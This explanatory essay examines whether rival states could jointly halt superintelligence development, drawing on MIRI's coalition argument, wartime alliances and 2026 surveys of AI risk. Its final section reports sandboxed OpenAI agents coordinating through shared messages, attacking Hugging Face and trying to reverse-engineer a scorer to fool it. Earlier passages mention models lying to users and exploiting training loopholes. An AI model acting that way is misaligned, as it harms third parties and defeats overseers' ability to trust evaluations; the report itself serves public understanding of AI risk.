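# Will the threat from advanced AI become clear enough, and external enough, for rival states to act together in time?

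## What is the coalition argument, and what is the objection to it?

The coalition argument holds that rival states, above all the United States and China, might act together to stop the development of superintelligent AI if they came to see advanced AI as a common threat, just as states that distrusted each other have formed wartime alliances against a common enemy. The comparison comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The obvious objection, which MIRI itself raises, is that an invading army is visible, comes from outside, and can be beaten by other armies, while none of this may be true of AI.

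### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition, many leading AI companies aim to build one within the coming decade.

Others define superintelligence more broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar brought before the US Congress in September 2026, would ban any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An executive order that President Trump signed the same month uses a much broader definition. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", and its definition, quoted in Business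 Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, includes everything that US law already counts as AI. American officials who use the term may therefore be referring to existing AI systems, such as chatbots.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. The worry arises because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and the behaviour emerges from the result. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably read a model's goals off its weights or set those goals by hand. Giving an AI the goals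 its makers intend is known as the alignment problem, and they take several ordinary failures as signs that developers have not solved it. Users can still word requests so that a model produces what its developer tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in the tasks they train on, and they sometimes lie to users.

With today's models, an operator can notice such a failure and retrain the model. The fear is that the same kind of failure could occur in a system that plans better than the people overseeing it. Scher and colleagues add that AI may soon do much of AI research. If so, the step from roughly human-level systems to far stronger ones could take months or a few years.

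Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences or similar venues, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic action, because governments tolerate far less risk elsewhere. They point to the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

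### The halt agreement

The proposed halt agreement is a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI capabilities from advancing until developers can build superintelligence safely. The draft caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, requires inspections of large clusters of AI chips, and restricts research that would make AI more capable. Existing AI applications could stay in use. The halt might last decades, because it is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, and nobody knows how long that will take.

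The United States and China both have to lead because a pause by one achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Company leaders who say they fear the technology face the same problem, since each expects the others to go ahead regardless. A joint halt would remove that reason to race, if each side could check that the other had stopped.

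The idea has public support. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed signatories as different as Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, and Steve Bannon. The number of signatories later passed 71,000. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their own treaty did not exist.

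### Why compare it to a wartime coalition?

The comparison addresses that missing will. MIRI's staff are often asked why states would accept a burdensome treaty that requires them to work with their rivals. *The Coalition*, an essay that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published on 24 November 2025, answers that states have done so whenever the alternative looked worse. It defines a defensive coalition as one "formed in order to defeat an urgent external threat", and its examples run from the Greek cities that resisted Persia, through the Allies of the Second World War, to the coalition that fought the Islamic State from 2014.

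At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less, but sees the figure as a reminder of how much states will spend when they think their survival is at stake. Coalitions also end when the threat does, and their members often plan for the aftermath while the fighting continues, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods. A halt that lasts only until superintelligence is safe to build would likewise end with the threat.

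Nuclear nonproliferation is the more familiar comparison, but MIRI considers it inadequate. Nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology from new owners, especially terrorists and unstable regimes, while letting the powers that already have it keep it. The halt agreement would forbid anyone, including superpowers and large companies, from creating the technology. It would also restrict the know-how needed to build it, so anyone who cheated would have to do years of research in secret before the final training run.

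MIRI still makes some use of the nuclear comparison. Its *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of the draft treaty, likens the treaty to the nonproliferation agreements and notes that its opening article follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is consistent with the coalition argument, because arms treaties supply models for inspections and export controls, while the wartime coalition is meant to explain why governments would want a treaty at all. If the coalition comparison fails, the proposal still has these mechanisms but loses its main explanation of why governments would agree to them.

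The essay's boldest claim is that a coalition can defeat a threat that deterrence cannot hold off. Deterrence works by threatening consequences that the other side would rather avoid. MIRI imagines a world in which one of the two superpowers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Elsewhere in this world, some governments and companies still believe that winning the race would bring them unlimited wealth and power, whatever the risks. Threats will not stop people who think the prize is that large, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

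Hendrycks and co-authors defend deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describing a standoff in which states hold back because rivals would sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this standoff would stay stable, because it depends on each state being able to see into the others' projects and damage them. Their doubt is reasonable, though inspectors under a halt agreement would need much of the same visibility. The larger difficulty with MIRI's argument is that it starts with one superpower already convinced and the other half-convinced. A sceptic of the coalition wants to know whether the world will ever get there.

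### The objection and MIRI's reply

MIRI states the objection briefly near the end of the essay, where it says one could reasonably say that the threat "isn't clear, external, or actually defeatable". Its reply is also brief. It argues that the threat will become clearer over time, and "hopefully it will become clear enough for action in time". It grants that AI is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is, but suggests that one can easily imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power.

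MIRI gives only half a sentence to whether such an adversary could be defeated, writing that one can also imagine its resounding defeat. That is very thin support, because being able to imagine a victory is no evidence that it would happen. The half-sentence also refers to a different opponent, an AI that is already running. In the passage on deterrence, the coalition fights people who are trying to build superintelligence, and it wins if they never succeed. Scher and colleagues insist that governments must stop dangerous systems before anyone has trained them. The draft treaty is a plan for stopping the builders, and it offers little help against a superintelligence that already exists.

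Clarity, externality and defeatability are separate conditions, and any of them could fail while the other two hold.

- **The threat could be external and defeatable without being clear.** Suppose that a foreign company is close to building a dangerous system and that closing a few data centres would stop it. If governments do not believe the warnings, they will leave the data centres open. MIRI's view of the present is close to this: Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, and that states are not worried enough to adopt it.
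- **It could be clear and defeatable without being external.** Nuclear war is the nearest precedent. *Keep the Coalition Large*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a ban, recalls that East and West both came to see nuclear war as a threat to humanity, distinct from the threat they posed to each other. They set up a hotline and signed treaties. No outside enemy brought them together, since the weapons were their own.
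- **It could be clear and external without being defeatable.** Every government might agree that a hostile superintelligence had escaped its makers, and find that it could outplan all of them.

If the threat isn't clear, no coalition forms. If there is no outside enemy, states may still cooperate, but in a way that looks more like arms control, in which each side restrains itself, and the wartime examples provide much weaker support for the coalition argument. If the threat can't be defeated, a coalition might form and lose, or states might see no point in joining one.

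A commenter on the forum copy of MIRI's *The Coalition* argued that states could form a coalition even if they did not think AI was hard to align, because a perfectly obedient AI in an opponent's hands is frightening enough. That danger is much easier to make clear, since governments already understand the threat of a rival with a better weapon. But it weakens the wartime comparison, because the enemy is now another member of the coalition. The commenter also hoped that Washington and Beijing would keep the technology from everyone further behind, which is nonproliferation again and would leave both free to continue developing it.

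### The timing condition

MIRI's reply on clarity depends on the words "in time". One can write the hope as an inequality, with every quantity measured in years:

t_clear + t_act < t_late

Here t_clear is the time from now until the danger is clear, t_act is the further time governments need to agree on a halt and enforce it, and t_late is the time from now until the last point at which joint action could still prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the danger becomes clear in three years and a working treaty takes two more. The treaty can then prevent the catastrophe only if t_late is more than five years. If t_late is four years, the evidence arrives before the catastrophe, but the treaty comes a year too late to prevent it.

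t_clear depends on when the threat becomes clear to those who can act. Researchers may be convinced for years while governments are not. A halt needs at least the governments of the United States and China, so t_clear is not reached until the slower of the two is worried enough to accept the sacrifices a halt would require. Private conviction may not be enough either, because a government that believes in the danger but thinks its rival does not will expect the rival to race on. Common knowledge helps here, meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that everyone else knows it. The Future of Life Institute says its statement aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

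Agreement and enforcement, which t_act measures, could happen in stages. In MIRI's *Summary*, the two governments begin with a joint pledge not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits that each can verify, and only then bring in the remaining countries. Some of this work can start before the danger is clear, which shortens t_act. Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to halt AI development on demand, even while those governments disagree about whether to use it.

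Nobody knows when t_late will come. In announcing *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI writes that there is likely a point of no return, after which humans could no longer recover from a failure of alignment, but admits that it cannot say when. A treaty may stop being useful even earlier, because inspection will get harder as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development.

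If the most convincing evidence comes from more capable systems, the progress that makes the danger clear also leaves less time to act on it. Slower progress would leave more time, but it might also delay the evidence. Scher and colleagues therefore advise against waiting. They want conservative limits now because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. MIRI's hope that the danger will become clear in time is a forecast about how governments will behave, and its own researchers would rather not have to rely on it.

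All of this assumes that there is a real danger to recognize. If superintelligence is very far off, or developers will be able to control it, as some people think, then t_late has no value, the inequality does not apply, and states that never see a clear threat have not missed one. People who hold this view can point out that most of the survey's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. A halt agreement would need Trump's signature while he is in office, and in November 2026 he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that it had some bad elements and needed watching.

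The timing condition covers only the mistake of acting too late. Governments could also act against a danger that never existed, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, give up the American lead in the field, hurt industry and financial markets, and add some risk of authoritarian abuse.

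## How clear was the danger when earlier rivals joined forces?

In the best-known wartime coalitions, the danger was visible for years before the rivals joined forces. The Greek cities had about nine years' notice that Persia meant to invade. China's Nationalists and Communists kept fighting each other for five years after Japan seized Manchuria. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939, after he had taken Austria and Czechoslovakia, and joined the Allies only when he attacked it. Most of those years count towards t_clear, the time until the slower government is worried enough to accept the burdens of joint action, though lack of evidence explains only part of the delay.

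### How states respond to a threat

States that face a dangerous power can look for allies against it, which scholars call balancing, or side with it, which they call bandwagoning. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt asked which of the two is more common. Older theories looked only at power and predicted that states would combine against the strongest. Walt replied that they combine against the most threatening state, which may not be the strongest. His balance-of-threat theory names four things that make a state threatening:

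- **Aggregate power** is its total resources, such as population, industry and technology.
- **Proximity** matters because, as Defense Priorities' *The balance of power* explains, states find it harder to project power over long distances.
- **Offensive capability** is its ability to attack others, for instance with a large mobile army.
- **Perceived intentions** are what other governments believe it wants.

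A state's power alone is not enough to make others ally against it. During the Cold War, the United States was richer and stronger than the Soviet Union, yet Western Europe allied with the Americans because the Soviet army was close by and Soviet leaders seemed hostile.

Walt found that states usually balance. Bandwagoning is most likely among weak states, especially when no ally can reach them in time or when they think they can appease the aggressor. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, challenged the view that balancing is the rule. He noted that statesmen have long expected bandwagoning, which is why they worry about falling dominoes, and he argued that states often join the stronger side for a share of the gains.

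A state can also leave the work to others, which Christensen and Snyder (1990) call buck-passing in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. They argue that the European powers did this in the 1930s, after doing the opposite in 1914, because leaders' beliefs about how a war would go had changed. In 1914 most leaders expected attackers to win quickly. Russia feared that Germany would defeat France and then turn east, so it invaded East Prussia before its own army was ready. By the late 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and expected defenders to hold out for years, so they thought they could let others fight first and deal with an exhausted aggressor later.

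*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) disputes this theory's claim about 1914, that fear of losing an ally drew states into the First World War. The theory's account of the 1930s matters more here because it concerns states that waited too long.

Schweller's later book, *Unanswered Threats*, studies what he calls underbalancing, when threatened states do too little or nothing. His definition, quoted in full in Resnick's 2007 review, also titled *Unanswered Threats*, ranks three forms of underbalancing by how typical they are. Sometimes a state fails to recognize the danger. More typically it recognizes the danger and doesn't react, and "more typically still" it reacts in "paltry and imprudent ways". If Schweller is right, unclear danger is the least common of the three problems.

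Schweller looks inside the threatened state for the causes of its response. He asks whether its leaders agree about the threat, whether they can work together, whether society holds together, and whether the government is secure enough to survive the consequences of acting. He expects the worst responses from fragmented states whose leaders have to worry about domestic politics. One government could therefore fail to act on the same evidence that led another to act.

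### The Greek cities and Persia, 481 BC

The Hellenic League is the best of the three cases for MIRI, because its members made peace with each other before the invaders arrived. Herodotus writes in Book 7 of his *Histories* that Darius of Persia began assembling a huge force after his defeat at Marathon in 490 BC. A revolt in Egypt delayed him, and his son Xerxes took up the plan. The Greeks, Herodotus says, learned of it long before the army marched. In 481 BC the cities that were willing to resist met and first agreed to end their wars with each other. The largest was between Athens and Aegina. Athens had built two hundred warships for that war and could now use them against Persia.

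Marathon had been something like a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger easier to imagine. The Greeks had seen one Persian landing and could picture a bigger one.

Even so, many Greeks stayed out or went over to the enemy. The Thessalians, the Thebans and most of the rest of Boeotia gave Xerxes earth and water, the tokens of submission. Argos, which had recently lost six thousand men to Sparta, asked the Spartans for a thirty-year peace and half the command. Sparta put off the first request and refused the second, so Argos stayed neutral. Herodotus also reports less flattering versions, including one in which the Argives had invited the Persians into Greece.

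Gelon, the ruler of Syracuse, offered two hundred ships and twenty thousand heavy infantry if he could lead the whole alliance, and later said he would settle for commanding either the army or the fleet. Sparta and Athens turned him down. He then sent an agent to Delphi with a large sum of money to give Xerxes if the Persians won. The Sicilians said that a Carthaginian attack had kept him at home. Corcyra promised help and manned sixty ships, but kept them waiting off the southern Peloponnese until the fighting was over, and later blamed the wind for their absence.

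These cities knew that Xerxes was coming, but they stayed out of the alliance because of old grievances, quarrels over command and a belief that Persia would win. That belief weakens the hope that clearer evidence will bring states together, because a frightening display of power can also persuade people that resistance is useless. When the Greeks sent three spies to Asia, Xerxes had them shown his entire army and sent home unharmed, expecting the Greeks to surrender once they heard how strong he was. The allies fought on anyway.

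The league then lost northern and central Greece, and the Persians devastated Athens. The Greeks won at sea at Salamis in 480 BC and on land at Plataea the next year. Herodotus thought that if the Athenians had fled or submitted, Persia would have ruled all of Greece.

### China, 1931 to 1937

Japan seized Manchuria in September 1931. Chiang Kai-shek, who led China's Nationalist government, knew Japan was dangerous, but he thought that China was still too weak to fight it and that he had to destroy the Communists first. He kept to these priorities while Japan took more of the north.

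In December 1936 Chiang flew to Xi'an to press Zhang Xueliang, a general from Manchuria, to attack the Communists. Zhang and another general, Yang Hucheng, arrested him instead and demanded that he stop the civil war and resist Japan. Communist envoys joined the negotiations, and Moscow, which wanted a united China to keep Japan occupied, favoured Chiang's release. He went free after thirteen days. He signed nothing, and historians still disagree about what he promised, but the campaign against the Communists stopped.

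In the Xi'an Incident, two generals whose men had already lost their homes to Japan, or feared they would be next, forced their commander to put fighting Japan first. The incident brought no important new evidence about Japan. The formal agreement that began the Second United Front in earnest came only in September 1937, after Japan had launched a full invasion and taken Beijing and Tianjin.

MIRI calls the united front between China's Nationalists and Communists a brief and uneasy alliance. In January 1941, while Japanese troops still occupied much of the country, Nationalist forces attacked a Communist army and killed thousands.

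### The Allies, 1936 to 1941

The Soviet Union and the Western powers, whose cooperation makes the case striking, were not on the same side until June 1941, although MIRI dates the wartime Allies from 1939.

Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, breaking the treaties that had kept it demilitarized. According to Christensen and Snyder, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Each government hoped the other would carry more of the burden.

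They had a much better chance to fight in September 1938, when Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia. He would have needed most of his army to overcome thirty-four Czech divisions, which would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west. Over the next year, Germany's western fortifications grew from 517 bunkers to 11,283, and the German divisions available there increased from eight to thirty-five. France refused to fight in 1938, when Britain offered no help, and declared war in 1939, when its military position was far worse.

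British officials felt safe behind the Channel and the French army, which allowed them, as Christensen and Snyder put it, to wait until all the evidence of Hitler's intentions was in. Some military judgements also varied with the audience. Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, warned French politicians that attacking Germany's fortifications would be bloody and bring no quick results, but he told the British that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder conclude that leaders partly bent their estimates to fit the policy they already wanted. More evidence might not have helped much, because some of the people assessing it had reasons to misread it.

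Stalin's reliance on others had the worst results. He believed that Britain and France could hold Germany off for a long time without him. In August 1939 he signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler and took eastern Poland as part of the bargain, combining buck-passing with what Schweller describes as bandwagoning for gain. When France collapsed in about six weeks in 1940, Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was still saying in June 1941 that only a fool would attack the Soviet Union, shortly before Germany invaded on 22 June.

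Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, promised to help the Soviet Union the day Germany invaded it. The United States had supplied Britain with arms since early in the war but joined the fighting only in December 1941, when Japan attacked it at Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it. Britain and France deserve some credit for going to war over Poland before anyone attacked them.

| Coalition | When the threat was visible | When the coalition formed | What triggered it | What was lost in between |
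|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League | From 490 BC, with the landing at Marathon and new Persian preparations | 481 BC | News that Xerxes was preparing to march | Little territory, but several possible allies; Athens and much of Greece fell after the league had formed |
| Second United Front | From September 1931, when Japan seized Manchuria | Truce in December 1936, formal agreement in September 1937 | Chiang's arrest at Xi'an, then the full Japanese invasion | Manchuria, more of northern China, Beijing and Tianjin |
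| Allies of the Second World War | From March 1936, and more plainly from 1938 | June to December 1941 | The German attack on the Soviet Union, then Pearl Harbor and Germany's declaration of war | Czechoslovakia, Poland, France and most of the rest of mainland Europe |

The dates in the second column are open to argument. E-International Relations' *Review* of Schweller's book observes that aggressors are generally easy to recognize in hindsight. In 1936 a reasonable person could believe that Hitler wanted only to undo the Treaty of Versailles. That belief was much harder to defend by March 1939, when he occupied Prague. Even counting from then, more than two years passed before the Soviet Union joined the Allies.

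### How AI scores on the same test

Walt designed his four factors for states, so they apply only loosely to AI. They still help explain why a government might find the Chinese or American army more alarming than a computer program.

| Factor | Persia, Japan and Germany | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | High. Other states could roughly count the soldiers, ships and factories | Low for now, since AI has no army or territory of its own. Potentially enormous for a superintelligence, but nobody can measure that in advance |
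| Proximity | High for some states, which could see that they were next | High for everyone. AI runs on networks and data centres inside each country, so no state is obviously first in line |
| Offensive capability | High, and proven in earlier campaigns | Moderate, for example in cyberattacks. The capability that MIRI fears most belongs to systems that don't exist yet |
| Perceived intentions | Hostile, after demands for submission or attacks on neighbours | Unclear. Most users meet AI as a helpful product, and nobody can reliably read a model's goals |

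Intentions are probably the hardest of the four to make clear. Xerxes sent heralds to demand submission, and even Hitler, who lied about his plans, revealed them when he took Prague. When an AI model deceives its testers, people can disagree about whether the deception shows a goal, a flaw in training or a badly designed test.

The larger problem for the coalition argument is that the other superpower scores higher than AI on Walt's criteria for a threat. To many people in Washington, China has great aggregate power, growing offensive capability and hostile intentions, and many people in Beijing think the same of the United States. If advanced AI makes each of them look stronger, Walt's theory predicts that they will balance against each other, which in practice means building more AI. The closest parallel is Chiang's decision in the early 1930s to put the Communists first even though he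 accepted that Japan was a threat. A government could likewise believe most of what MIRI says about superintelligence and still decide that its rival is the more urgent problem.

Christensen and Snyder's work suggests that whether states wait to act may depend on how quickly their leaders expect a failure of AI control to unfold. Leaders who think it would be slow, and that developers' safeguards will probably hold, have the same reason to wait that Britain had in 1938. If they think one failed system could decide the outcome within weeks, waiting looks reckless, as it did to Russia in 1914. By this logic, governments may need to be persuaded both that AI is dangerous and that they would have no time to recover from a failure.

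### What the list of coalitions leaves out

MIRI's essay lists seven coalitions, all of which formed. Such a list can show that rivals who combined usually faced a serious threat, but the coalition argument depends on how often rivals who face a serious threat combine in time. To find out, one would have to start with the threats and include cases in which the rivals combined too late or not at all.

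It is easy to find cases where states joined forces too late or not at all. Demosthenes began warning the Athenians about Philip of Macedon in 351 BC, but Athens and its old enemy Thebes did not ally against Philip until 339 BC, and they lost the decisive battle the following year. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia. It fought him in 1806 without Austria and lost about half its territory. Schweller's book covers interwar Britain and France, as well as tiny Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s.

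These failures are also a selected list, so they can't prove that coalitions usually fail. Walt's finding that balancing is more common than bandwagoning is better evidence for MIRI than its own examples, because his comparison included states that bandwagoned. But a state that balances after losing half its territory still counts as balancing, so his result is better evidence of which side states end up on than of whether they get there in time.

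The coalitions in MIRI's examples could also be late and still win. The Athenians abandoned their city and fought from their ships. The Nationalist government retreated up the Yangtze to Chongqing, and the Soviet Union moved whole factories east, beyond the reach of the German army. The Allies could still win after losing nearly all of mainland Europe, so t_late in the timing condition was far off.

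If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a halt that began after the first uncontrollable system was running would be too late, like an alliance formed after every member had surrendered, because states would have nowhere to retreat to. The wartime comparison fits better if failures of AI control are gradual and recoverable, because governments could then learn from early losses as the Allies did. But anyone who expects such failures has less reason to want a halt.

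### Can such bitter rivals cooperate at all?

MIRI's examples do counter the claim that the United States and China distrust each other too much to cooperate. Chiang's forces and the Communists had spent most of a decade trying to destroy each other. Athens and Aegina were at war when they made peace to face Persia. More recently, American and Iranian forces fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. The United States and China are serious rivals, but they are not at war, and they have embassies, regular summits and a great deal of trade.

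Christensen and Snyder give a further reason to think that hostility is not the main obstacle. Republican France and tsarist Russia had little in common, yet they formed a tight alliance before 1914. Some historians blame the later failure to stop Hitler on distrust between capitalist France and communist Russia, but Christensen and Snyder find that leaders' expectations about the war explain the difference between the two periods better than ideology does.

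Having only two leading powers may also help. Christensen and Snyder draw on Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, who argued that buck-passing is a problem when there are several great powers. When there are just two, neither can expect a smaller state to do the job. If only the United States and China can halt the development of superintelligence, neither can leave it to a third country. But Waltz's argument fits this case imperfectly, because he was describing two powers that oppose each other. Two powers facing a shared danger could each still hope that the other would make the larger sacrifice.

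Cooperation between enemies also tends to be short. By MIRI's dates, none of its seven coalitions lasted more than about ten years. The longest was the Second United Front, whose members were killing each other well before it ended. The halt agreement might have to last for decades, and if it worked, its members would have no daily reminder of why they had joined, as they would with an army at the border.

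## How clear is the danger from advanced AI now, and to whom?

About half of AI researchers now put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 10% or more, and most Americans tell pollsters they are worried. The US government does not share this view, at least in public. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Concern among researchers and voters brings t_clear closer only if it persuades the US and Chinese governments.

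Before 2026, warnings about advanced AI rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments. That year, AI agents broke into real companies' computer systems.

### Researchers

The best recent measurement of researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

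AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean up to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 researchers. Their median answer to the same question was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when fairly few change their minds. The smaller rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion moved.

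The low response rate may have biased the results, which can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the question was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts avoided the worst of this problem by inviting people based on their publications, but it thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The AI Impacts survey also predates every incident of 2026.

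The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, five years earlier than the estimate from the 2023 round. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a survey of nearer dangers by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds while reading one another's reasoning. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* is 21.5%, for AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities.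 But the MIT groups counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a very bad cyberattack might reach that level without threatening humanity. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which IDM also cites, put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

Researchers who see a danger do not all want to slow down. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 researchers online in early October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, and 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These figures are rough because there were so few respondents.

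### Laboratory staff

The evidence of how the people who build the most advanced models see the danger consists mostly of individual statements. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives privately admit fears that they tone down for the press.

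Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes his reply. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

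Staff who speak out are probably more worried than colleagues who stay quiet, so these statements can't show what a typical employee thinks. Some people also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, which Coxon denied. That motive would more plausibly explain a chief executive's warning than Coxon's, since he gave up his job.

Insiders' precise numbers are no more trustworthy than the surveys'. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the odds.

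### The public

How worried Americans seem about AI depends on the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about extinction without thinking it likely. More respondents in the October poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

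Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. That matters for the wartime comparison because a public that mainly fears misuse may see foreign governments and criminals as the enemy.

The polls also show more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 8 in 10 respondents wanted AI to stay under human control. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, its poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The halt agreement goes further than slowing development.

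Views differ moderately by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. All of these polls surveyed only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in China.

### Governments

Trump's "hoax" remark and his later description of the technology as "almost completely good" are the clearest signs that the White House is not convinced of the danger. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that Trump was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. She may have been using "superintelligence" in the administration's broad sense, but a government that describes AI as a race it intends to win is far from proposing a halt.

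Other officials take loss of control more seriously. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a practical threshold that a system crosses when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it. That month the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. Neither country develops the most advanced models.

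When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should control military AI, they acknowledged one danger of autonomous systems. This does not mean that either of them thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. What officials say in public may also differ from what they believe in private.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or browsing the web, to complete a task. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

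Some of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the agents' shared software store, and others soon found them. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

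Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject any answer they had cheated to get. Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although early press reports assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the effort gained them nothing.

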